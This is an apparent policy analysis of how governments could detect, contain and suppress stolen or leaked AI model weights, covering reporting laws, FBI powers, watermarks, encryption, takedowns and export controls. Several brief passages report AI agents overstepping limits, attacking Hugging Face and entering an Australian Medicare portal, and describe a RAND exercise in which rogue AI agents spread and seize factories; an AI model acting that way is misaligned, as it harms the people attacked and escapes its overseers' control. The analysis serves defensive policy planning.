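Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. A watermark is a hidden mark that can show whose copy a file came from. This is useful for punishing the person responsible and deciding which customers to trust, but it doesn't identify the people who downloaded the file after an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan.

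In June 2023, three months after the LLaMA leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote that the model was available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". They asked Meta what it had done to track who was distributing LLaMA, how people were adapting it, and what they were using it for. A developer cannot reliably answer these questions when the model runs on other people's computers.

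Tracking a leaked model gets harder as people alter it. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. An investigator looking for the original file may not recognize these versions.

Investigators would still find many of the holders. People who share a file over BitTorrent normally reveal their internet addresses to one another, so an investigator who joins the network can record them. Hosting companies have account records, and some cooperate without a court order. For example, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the LLaMA weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

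These methods work best against people who aren't hiding. A careful holder can download through a service that conceals their address, or get the files from a friend on a hard drive. Finding a holder is also only useful if the government can then act. A military research institute in a hostile country, for example, will ignore an American court order.

This premise varies more between leaks than the other four. After a theft, the FBI may already know the name and address of the only holder, but it will almost certainly never find everyone who has the weights after a public leak.

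### Stopping every holder

The more holders there are, the less likely the government is to stop all of them. Stopping a holder means deleting all of that holder's copies or making them unusable. Suppose the government has a 0.9 probability of stopping any one holder, and success against one doesn't affect success against another. The probability of stopping all *n* holders is then 0.9ⁿ.

| Holders | Probability of stopping all of them | Average number left |
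|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 5 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a government could stop a holder. To have a 90% chance of stopping all fifty holders, the government would need about a 99.8% chance of stopping each one.

In reality, the outcomes would not be independent, because one action can affect many copies. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), Meta accused a GitHub project of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. Meta alleged that all or most of the linked copies users had made of the project infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. Treating them as 403 independent attempts would have made success look nearly impossible. But the notice did not delete the weights from the computers of people who already had them, so the number of projects greatly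 overstates how many holders it stopped.

A single event can also put many holders out of reach. If a country refuses to cooperate, the US government may be unable to reach any of the holders there. News of the first arrest might lead others to hide their copies or send them to friends, which would add new holders during the search.

The government's chance of stopping every holder can't be higher than its chance of stopping the most difficult one, however the holders are connected. If it were certain to stop 49 holders but had a 5% chance of stopping the 50th, its chance of containing the model would be 5%. A single holder protected by a state can therefore prevent containment as effectively as many holders can.

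One holder can also do a lot of damage. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a series of breaches in South Korea in late September and early October 2026, which affected several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool built in China and powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model had not been leaked, and the reports don't show how much of the damage depended on it. But taking the same tools away from thousands of other users would not have protected the banks from this attacker.

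Most people who download a leaked model will never attack anyone, so the premise matters less in practice. Suppose fifty people hold the model and each has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack. If the government does nothing, there is a 64% chance of at least one attack. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each holder, that falls to about 10%. The government would almost certainly fail at containment, since its chance of stopping all fifty is only 0.5%, but it would still prevent most of the expected harm.

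That example is too optimistic in assuming that dangerous holders are as easy to stop as harmless ones. The people with the most skill and the worst intentions will probably hide best. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that when GitHub and Hugging Face take a model down, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier, but motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. The government would therefore prevent fewer attacks than calculated, and the attacks that remained would tend to be the more serious ones.

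### No recall, but possibly a response

The five premises make a convincing case that a widely shared model cannot be recalled. Deleting the developer's own copy would be pointless, and no official can make unknown people in other countries give up theirs. Better laws would not change this, because the difficulty is finding and reaching those people.

The government can still reduce harm without stopping every holder. It might delay a dangerous holder for a month while software companies repair the flaws the model can find, or make the model too expensive for some attackers to run. Wasil and colleagues write that the government has "few options" after the weights spread, which is weaker than saying it has none. Their advice to put most of the effort into prevention is reasonable, because one well-guarded server is easier to deal with than fifty holders. But some effort should still go into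 response, since prevention may fail and officials will then have to act.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took a different view of models whose weights are public from the start. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights at that time and told the government to maintain the capacity to respond quickly to specific risks. That advice implies that officials can still do something after release. However, NTIA also wanted to preserve the option of restricting some classes of model later, so it did not assume that a quick response would always be enough.

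The public evidence is a poor guide to how well a determined government would contain leaked or stolen weights. LLaMA and WizardLM 2 spread despite efforts by Meta and Microsoft to take them down, but the companies only withdrew files or sent notices, and the models posed little danger. The companies had no power to seize computers, and no intelligence agency was looking for the copies. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft as of December 2025. A government with warrants and a strong reason to act might contain more than those companies did, but it might also face a foreign intelligence service rather than hobbyists.

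### The argument on the three test cases

In the traced-copy case, the thief can run the model without the developer and remove its safeguards, but the leak does not remove most of the government's options, because there is only one holder to stop and American courts can reach that holder. The danger is that the thief will send the model elsewhere. If the thief immediately starts sending a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit connection and investigators arrive three hours later, about two-thirds of the file has already gone. Even that fragment might be usable after some retraining. Investigators therefore need to seize the computer and find out whether it sent anything. A prepared plan could achieve more in this kind of leak than in any other, but Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario skips it, going straight from a stolen copy to a foreign power using the model.

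The foreign-held copy also has only one holder, so the way chances multiply across many holders hardly matters. Containment is difficult because the holder is hidden, ignores American courts, and can easily copy the weights. Even if the United States found the right building and disabled every computer in it, the holder could start again from a backup on a single hard drive. But with only one holder, Wasil and colleagues' suggestion of coordinating with everyone who has the weights is at least conceivable, because it means negotiating with one government, provided American officials can work out which one.

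All five premises apply to the public leak. If a thousand people had the weights, stopping 99% of them would leave about ten, and some of those might already be sharing versions with the refusals removed. The government can't negotiate with people it can't identify, and it can never be sure it has found the last copy. It can still make the files harder for casual users to find, but hospitals, banks and software companies should prepare as if a capable attacker already has the model.

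## Detecting a leak and responding in the first days

A traced copy can become a public leak if the thief uploads the files to a file-sharing network before investigators reach the computer, and people in other countries may have working copies by the next morning. The thief could also send the files to a foreign intelligence service and wipe the American computer, making the traced copy a foreign-held one. The government can't reverse either change, so a lot depends on how quickly the developer notices a theft, tells the government and helps it find out who has the weights.

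### What can go wrong at each step

An intruder would need about four and a half hours to copy a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Until the copy finishes, the developer can cut the connection and leave the intruder with only part of the model. To do that in time, someone has to notice the transfer, realize that it isn't a routine backup, and have permission to interrupt a system that customers may be using.

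If nobody does, the intruder has a full copy by early afternoon and can start sending it elsewhere. The same connection could carry five more copies by Tuesday afternoon. The developer's records may show which computer received the files, but that information soon becomes less useful. A thief who rented the computer can pass the files on and end the rental, and the computer's owner may then wipe the disk for the next customer.

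Once the developer discovers the intrusion, it still has to find out whether the intruder reached the weights. Its first instinct will be to lock the intruder out, which is clearly right while files are still leaving. But this also alerts the thief. A thief who had planned to sell one copy quietly may then hide several more or publish the weights. If the transfer has already finished, investigators might learn more by watching the intruder for a few hours, at the risk that more copies leave in the meantime.

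The developer then has to tell the government, because a company can't get a search warrant or ask police in an allied country to seize a server. It can ask a hosting company to preserve a disk, but the hosting company may refuse. Managers may delay reporting because they want to be sure of the facts first, or because they fear lawsuits or an order like the one in June 2026. That order gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Officials would probably hear about thefts sooner if developers trusted them not to respond with such an order.

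Attribution, or working out who took the weights, can take much longer than the theft. Until investigators have an answer, officials can't tell whether they need a search warrant or a negotiator. Waiting for certainty gives the thief more time to make copies, but searching an innocent employee's home would warn the real thief.

### How long discovery and notice took in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents provide some real delays, although neither was a theft of weights.

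AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack within five days of its start, while OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the probable attackers. In nine days, a thief could send out two terabytes at about 21 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

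The other incident went unreported for much longer. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. It told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the agent got in and between ten days and six weeks after finding out.

One reason for such delays may be the number of cases. *What Also Happened*, a post by the commentator thezvi, quotes an OpenAI statement that the company was notifying affected organizations on a rolling basis and had already notified dozens. The post also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. An alert about stolen weights could sit in a queue like that for days unless the developer has a rule that moves it to the front. Thezvi thinks OpenAI has become much faster at responding to incidents, though it is still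 slow to disclose them.

Developers might notice a real theft sooner, since they presumably watch the servers that hold their weights more closely than OpenAI watched its test agents. But a professional spy would try harder to stay hidden.

### Who has to report a theft

Laws in California and New York set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but neither law clearly requires a developer to report a theft of weights that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

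California's SB 53, which is already in force, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the law, the theft of such a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that learned a foreign state had stolen its most dangerous model would therefore have no duty to report the theft under that clause if nobody had been killed or injured.

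SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline may not cover a dangerous theft because, read literally, it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Only one part of that definition requires no actual harm, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That part might apply if the model copied itself out, but not if a person stole it.

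New York's rule was originally stricter. The RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to report events including theft, accidental release and escape of weights, according to the National Law Review. The event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, but the harm did not have to happen first. Lawmakers then replaced that text, and the Assembly's version of the replacement, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same condition about death or injury as California's law.

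New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company therefore can't postpone its report just by continuing to investigate. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

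An Illinois law takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it follows the other two laws in significant part, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's deadline as 72 hours.

| Law | Usual deadline for a critical incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
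| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |

None of these state offices can send the FBI to seize a computer. California and New York let their offices pass reports to the federal government but don't require it, so the federal government could hear about an incident even later, or not at all.

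The executive order of June 2026 did not create a federal duty to report stolen weights. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require developers to report critical incidents within 24 hours, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). General federal rules on hacking may apply to some developers, such as those with defense contracts, but a rule written for stolen customer records may not fit stolen weights. A developer can still call the FBI voluntarily on the first day. Acting on the traced copy would require such a call, because even a 24-hour deadline leaves the thief enough time to make several copies.

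### Who would lead in Washington

The FBI would probably lead the search for a thief in the United States, while intelligence agencies looked for copies abroad. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could help the developer secure its systems. CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tested Fable 5's safeguards, could help determine what the stolen model can do.

It is less clear who would choose between their plans. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies were responsible for judging a model's risk and deciding on restrictions, according to Spencer Fane. They were asking about models that developers still controlled, and a theft would involve more agencies and leave less time to settle who decides.

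The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives several agencies jobs that would help after a theft. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary arrangement with developers, the government would get access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Officials who had tested a model before it was stolen could skip much of the work of finding out how dangerous it was. The Treasury Department is to lead a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, which would matter if the stolen model were good at exploiting them.

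But the order does not assign responsibility for responding to a theft. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is different from stealing a model. The testing arrangement is also uncertain. Officials had until 1 August to set it up, and Spencer Fane found that the date passed without a publicly confirmed framework.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed with President Trump on outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. An outside reviewer might notice weak security around the weights or find signs of a theft that the company had missed. However, the accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force, so officials could not rely on it to make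 a reluctant company share its records in the first few hours.

Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it will also deal with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its charter covers the gap in reporting more directly than the order or the accord. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force is to review how companies report breaches and hacks to the government and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law.

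Clayton said the group had 120 days to produce its report, so it would be due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Until then, the Force is mainly studying the problem. The other leaders Trump named run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel office. Clayton can bring in the intelligence agencies, but the FBI and CISA would do much of the work in the traced-copy case, and Trump did not name the head of either agency as a leader of the Force.

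### What officials do when they don't know the attacker

RAND has tested how senior advisers might handle an AI crisis with an unknown attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. About two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other organizations. The players in the fourth run were all current or former government officials.

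The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who had carried out the attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents had since spread around the world and started taking over factories.

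In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation, so the players needed to know who was responsible before committing to a plan.

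The players also looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also made them more willing to take disruptive preventive measures.

A theft of weights would create a similar conflict. If the FBI suspects an employee who hasn't yet found a buyer, it will want secrecy until it can make an arrest, because a public warning could panic the employee into releasing the files. If the weights are already spreading online, officials should warn hospitals and banks immediately so they can prepare. Some actions make sense in both situations, such as saving the developer's records, checking whether the intruder still has access, and quietly preparing a warning.

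The exercise is weaker evidence about what a real government would do. The attackers in its scenario had not stolen a model, and the players did not face real deaths as they talked. RAND's notetakers summarized the discussions, and the exercise did not test whether any of the advice would have worked. Still, the players included former deputy secretaries and others with experience of such decisions, and they said the country had not done the thinking a response plan requires. They also wanted a way to analyze AI models quickly, which may require help from the AI companies because they have so much of the expertise.

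### Preparing before a leak

A written plan could settle many of these questions in advance. It could name the official who takes the developer's first call, the prosecutor who seeks a warrant at night, and the person who decides when to stop watching a thief and intervene. It could also list contacts at large hosting companies and include a draft warning to likely targets. The plan should include a way to communicate outside the developer's network, since an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to read the staff's messages.

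A plan would mainly save time after a theft. If it cuts the delay between discovery and a search from two days to six hours, the thief has 42 fewer hours to make copies. Organizers could measure the delay in a drill by staging a false alert at a developer and recording how long a prosecutor takes to get enough facts to ask for a warrant. RAND's exercise took only two hours and required no preparation from its players, so officials could easily run a version about stolen weights several times a year.

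Identifying marks in the weights help investigators find the source of a leak. Mistral's watermark, for example, helped trace its leaked model to a customer's employee. A developer can also give every stored copy a slightly different mark, perhaps by changing the weights too little to affect the model's answers. The mark in a leaked file can then show which server or partner it came from. This leaves investigators with fewer people to question and lets the developer keep working with partners whose copies did not leak.

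Someone who stores the weights at lower precision may erase such tiny marks without trying, and a thief with two copies can compare them to find the differences. A mark that the developer trains into the model's answers may last longer, though further training might remove it. Investigators also need the file, or at least a way to question the model, so a mark is of little use for a copy held abroad that outsiders cannot access.

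A limit on outgoing data should depend on how long the developer is likely to take to detect a theft. If detection could take six weeks, the developer has to keep total outgoing traffic below about 4 megabits per second to stop a thief from copying two terabytes before then.

That may be less of a burden than it sounds, because text takes up little space. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out about a third of a megabit per second. If the developer limited it to one megabit per second, copying two terabytes from that server would take about six months. But a thief who copied different parts from 100 such servers could finish in under two days, so the developer also needs a limit for the whole site. A model that produces video would need a much higher limit.

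The same limits can help officials after a theft, because officials can use them to calculate the most that a thief could have taken. If an intruder had access for two days through a connection capped at ten megabits per second, the intruder could have sent at most 216 gigabytes over it, about a tenth of the model. Officials would have good reason to think the intruder lacked a complete copy, unless the intruder had found another route or had greatly shrunk the model before sending it.

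Encryption can do more than slow a thief down if the thief can't read the weights from a server's memory. Some newer chips guard against this by keeping the key and the readable weights inside protected hardware, which receives the key only after proving that it is running software the developer has approved. A thief who copies the encrypted files can't copy the key the same way.

If a thief takes only encrypted files, the developer can re-encrypt its own weights with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one. The stolen files then stay unreadable, even on computers abroad or on thousands of strangers' hard drives, which is otherwise impossible to ensure after a leak. This doesn't work if someone forgets a backup of the old key, or if the thief has already extracted the key or the readable weights, for instance through a flaw in the chip or with help from an employee who can approve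 software. The developer therefore needs to know where all its keys are before a theft, and to have practiced replacing them without locking itself out of its own model.

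## Recovering, deleting and suppressing copies

When a thief has readable weights, replacing a key doesn't help, so officials have to deal with the copies themselves. They can seize the computer that holds a copy, delete the files over a network, get a hosting company to take them down, or forbid people from keeping or sharing them.

| Action | Main legal basis | What officials need to know first |
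|---|---|---|
| Seize the computer | Ordinary search warrant | Where the computer is and how it relates to a crime |
| Delete files remotely | Remote search warrant | How to get into the computer, and whether the case fits the rule on remote searches |
| Have a host remove files | Copyright notice, or the host's own terms | Where the file or link is posted |
| Forbid keeping or sharing | Court order, export controls or a new law | Whom the order should bind |

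### Seizing the computer

To get an ordinary search warrant, an FBI agent has to show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular place holds evidence of a crime, stolen property or something used to commit the crime. In the traced-copy case, the developer's records of files going to a known computer should be enough. The judge can take the agent's oath by telephone.

If the thief rented the computer, agents can serve the warrant on the hosting company, whose staff can disconnect the machine from the network long before anyone removes a disk. Agents should wait longer to switch it off, because doing so erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of the key to an encrypted disk and the only signs of where the thief has sent the files. Agents also need the company's help to find backups, since cloud storage often keeps several copies of each file.

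Traffic records can then show whether the thief had time to pass the model on. If the computer has sent out more data than the model contains, investigators should assume a second copy exists and look for it.

The developer can also go to court itself. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a judge to order the seizure of property, without warning its owner, to stop a trade secret from spreading. An FBI warrant would probably be quicker, but the developer can ask for this order if prosecutors hesitate.

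Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president a much broader power. In a national emergency, the president can close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress wrote this with radio in mind. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that the definition could arguably cover most computers and data centers used for AI, but that no president has ever used the power and courts might reject that reading. Officials don't need to take that legal risk to shut down or seize a single computer if they know where it is.

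The FBI needs help from the local police to recover or delete a copy held abroad. An allied government may provide it within hours, but a government that holds or shelters the copy will not help. After a public leak, agents can seize computers only from people they have identified, and if many people have copies, some will remain even if most seizures succeed. Agents would do better to start with people who post altered versions than with curious students who have never run the model.

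### How the FBI deleted PlugX

Agents sometimes need to search a computer without knowing where it is. Until December 2016 that was a legal problem, because federal magistrate judges could generally approve searches only within their own districts, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) says the problem was growing as more people hid their locations online. The judiciary's advisory committee approved a change to the rule after a three-year process and rejected critics' objections as misinformed, according to Caldwell's *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*.

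The change added paragraph (b)(6) to Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*. It lets a judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred approve a remote search of computers elsewhere, and the seizure or copying of files on them. Agents can use it in either of two situations:

- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer or the information is.
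- Agents are investigating illegal damage to computers, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

The FBI used the provision about damaged computers to remove PlugX, malicious software that lets hackers explore an infected computer and steal its files. Agents attributed this version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group they believe the Chinese government paid. The software spread through USB drives, and most owners of infected computers didn't know it was there.

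The hackers had built one control server's internet address into PlugX, so infected computers contacted that server for instructions. French police gained access to the server. With their help, the FBI could use it to request each computer's internet address, which showed whether the computer was in the United States. If it was, the server sent a self-delete command that the hackers had built into PlugX. The command made PlugX stop running and erase its files and the settings that started it with Windows. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect the owner's legitimate files or send their contents to anyone, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*.

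Each warrant lasted only 14 days, so the FBI applied nine times. The first warrant dates from 28 August 2024 and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced that January that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States over those four months.

In December the FBI told the judge that there were probably still numerous infected machines in the country. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. One computer can use many addresses over time, so that figure can't be used to work out what share of the infected computers the FBI cleaned. The deletion command could reach a computer only when PlugX on it contacted the server, so a machine that stayed offline kept its copy.

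The FBI had tried remote removal before. In 2021 it sought a warrant under the same provision to uninstall web shells from Microsoft Exchange email servers (Justice Department, 2021). Web shells are small programs that hackers leave behind to control a server. In February of that year, an agent had applied for a similar warrant for computers infected with Emotet, another kind of malware (Newman, 2021, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*). In all three operations, the FBI wanted to remove something that hackers had put on other people's computers.

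### Whether the rule reaches someone who chose to download

Unlike PlugX victims, people who deliberately download leaked weights almost certainly fall outside the provision about damaged computers, so the FBI couldn't use it against them however many districts they live in. Federal law defines damage to a computer as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A downloader's computer works as well as before and has one more file on it.

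It might be able to use that provision if the thief hid the model on unsuspecting people's computers. Chinese state-sponsored hackers once controlled more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. A two-terabyte model split evenly among that many devices would take up ten megabytes on each. The owners would be victims, as they were with PlugX, and would have little reason to object if the FBI deleted the pieces.

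The provision about concealed locations fits a willing downloader better, because many people who want a leaked model will hide their internet address. Agents would still need probable cause to believe the computer is connected with a crime. They could search an innocent person's computer for evidence, but once they have one copy of the weights, they can hardly justify taking thousands more as evidence. They would have to argue instead that the file is stolen property or that the person has no right to keep it.

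The judge would also have to accept deletion as a kind of seizure. That was easy with PlugX, because none of the computers' owners wanted the malware. Someone who downloaded the weights may insist that keeping them is legal, and remote deletion would destroy the disputed file before they could make that argument. A cautious judge might let agents copy the file or take the computer, but not erase anything.

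Even with a warrant, the FBI needs a technical way to reach a stolen copy. It could delete the PlugX malware because PlugX contacted a server and had a command to delete itself. A file of weights can't do either, because it is only data for other software to read. Some older model formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so a developer could in principle make a stolen copy report its location. But careful users already guard against hidden code. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it allows only secure file formats. A thief could convert the weights to one of these formats before running them.

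Remote deletion would therefore do little in most of the test cases. It might help with the traced copy if agents can reach the computer over the internet sooner than they can reach the building, but deletion could erase evidence of other copies. Agents would have no lawful way to use it on a hostile state's computers. In the public leak, the FBI might use remote searches against a few people who hide their locations and keep distributing dangerous versions. It would have to find a way into each computer, and some of those computers might turn out to be abroad.

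### Getting hosts to take files down

A host can remove a file in minutes without knowing who uploaded it. To have a file removed by legal means, a copyright owner usually sends the host a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 identifying the file. A host that acts promptly avoids liability for its user's infringement. Hosts can also remove files under their own terms of service.

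Officials can't send a copyright notice for a model that the government doesn't own, so the developer has to. Officials can still ask a host to remove the file. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, so they are on safer legal ground if they explain the danger than if they hint at punishment.

Takedowns did not stop LLaMA or WizardLM 2 from spreading, even though GitHub acted on Meta's copyright notice and Microsoft quickly deleted its own page. LLaMA was hard to remove partly because it spread over BitTorrent, which doesn't need a central host. A BitTorrent link can be a short line of text that software uses to find people who have pieces of the file. When GitHub removes a page containing the link, the pieces stay on those people's computers, and anyone who saved the link can repost it or send it privately.

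Hosts can check for stolen files without waiting for notices by calculating a cryptographic hash of each upload. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Uren reports that DoorDash uses hashes to check that its model files are the ones it expects. If a developer sent the hashes of its stolen files to the main hosting companies, those companies could automatically block exact copies, even if the uploader had renamed them.

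Someone who changes a single weight would get past that check. A better test would compare the weights themselves, for example by sampling a few thousand and checking whether nearly all of them are close to the original. Light retraining to remove a model's refusals usually changes most weights very little, so this test could also detect many altered versions. It would not detect a copy in an encrypted archive, and a small website may not bother to run it. But if the largest hosts adopted such a test, people would be much less likely to come across the model by accident.

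This could stop a thief from passing on the traced copy through an ordinary cloud service. It makes no difference to a state that keeps its copy on its own computers. It mostly deters casual users in the case of the public leak.

### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

A copyright notice may fail if the sender doesn't own a copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether model weights can be copyrighted. American copyright law protects original works by human authors. Engineers choose the training data, the architecture and many of the settings, but a computer calculates the billions of numbers in the file.

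A developer could compare itself to a photographer, who owns the copyright in a picture because of the choices behind it, even though the camera recorded the image. An opponent would answer that a photographer chooses how the picture will look, while nobody at the developer chose any particular weight for what it expresses. The opponent could add that copyright doesn't cover methods of operation, and weights are a method for turning one piece of text into another.

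This uncertainty may not matter in the first few days, because hosts usually remove the material without waiting for the dispute to be settled. But the user who posted it can send a counter-notice. The host then normally puts the file back after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Most people who post stolen weights won't want to send a counter-notice, since it requires a name and address. But a researcher or campaigner willing to be named could force the developer to defend its copyright in court. If the developer lost, hosts would have less reason to obey its notices.

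Trade-secret law gives the developer a stronger claim against the thief, who took something valuable that the developer had worked to keep confidential. But information that everyone can download generally stops being a trade secret, so the claim would be weaker against people who found the file after it became public. Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, so it would be more useful in a public leak if courts accepted the claim.

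### Export controls on a file that is already public

The Commerce Department can place non-public software on its control list, and posting such software on the internet can count as an export. But the department generally can't control "published" software, which the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define as software made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the EAR therefore generally can't stop someone from publishing open-source software.

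It is less clear what happens when a thief publishes the weights. Read literally, the definition requires only that the public can get the file and pass it on freely, which is true once the weights are on BitTorrent. A lawyer for someone who reposts them would argue that they are no longer subject to the EAR, whoever posted them first.

The government could answer that the restrictions still exist, because only the developer had the right to lift them. Otherwise, a thief could free a controlled item from export law by committing a second offense, exporting it without a license. This reading is sensible, but a court might hesitate to punish ordinary users under a definition that doesn't mention permission. Before a leak, Commerce could reduce the doubt by amending the regulations to exclude stolen material from the definition of "published".

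Other export rules restrict what a person does, so they may apply even to a public file. American citizens and companies need a license to support the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons abroad, and the EAR define "support" very broadly. The Institute for Law & AI notes an argument that giving someone access to a model could sometimes count as support. The rule might then cover an American who helps a known weapons program set up a leaked model. It is much harder to apply to someone who posts a link for strangers, because it depends on what the person knows about how others will use the help.

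IEEPA gives the president power over foreign transactions, but it exempts information and informational materials, and it is unsettled whether weights fall within that exemption. There may also be no transaction to block. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, notes that people can use open-source software without a transaction and so avoid controls on investment deals. The same is true of downloading leaked weights for free from a stranger.

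The government has narrower powers over models that help with particular weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the attorney general can ask a court to stop the disclosure of secret data about nuclear weapons. Under the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, the government can sue to stop someone from knowingly helping a foreign state or an organization acquire biological weapons. The Institute for Law & AI found no precedent for using the biological weapons law against a technology that only might help a third party. A public warning that a leaked model helps people acquire biological weapons would make it harder for those reposting it to claim ignorance, but the government would still have to show whom they were helping.

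### The arguments over whether weights are speech

Any order against sharing weights will probably face a challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. Courts sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The federal appeals court in San Francisco did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

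Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that weights are closer to object code, because they are instructions to a machine and people don't discuss the individual numbers. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write, read and debate them. The Institute for Law & AI similarly thinks the case for restricting weights may be stronger than for other code, because people can't read or interpret weights.

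The opposing argument is that a language model's function is to express things. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, where an architect's decorative plans are expressive but the elevator shafts are not. Critics can reply that nobody can divide a model's weights this way, because the same weights make it work and shape what it writes. Researchers also publish weights so that others can test and build on their results, which resembles the academic exchange that helped Bernstein.

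Mark and Scher have the better argument about a bare file of weights. But *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts, as they acknowledge, and a judge could decide that publishing a model communicates something even if no single weight does. The government would be safer preparing to defend its order as if weights were speech.

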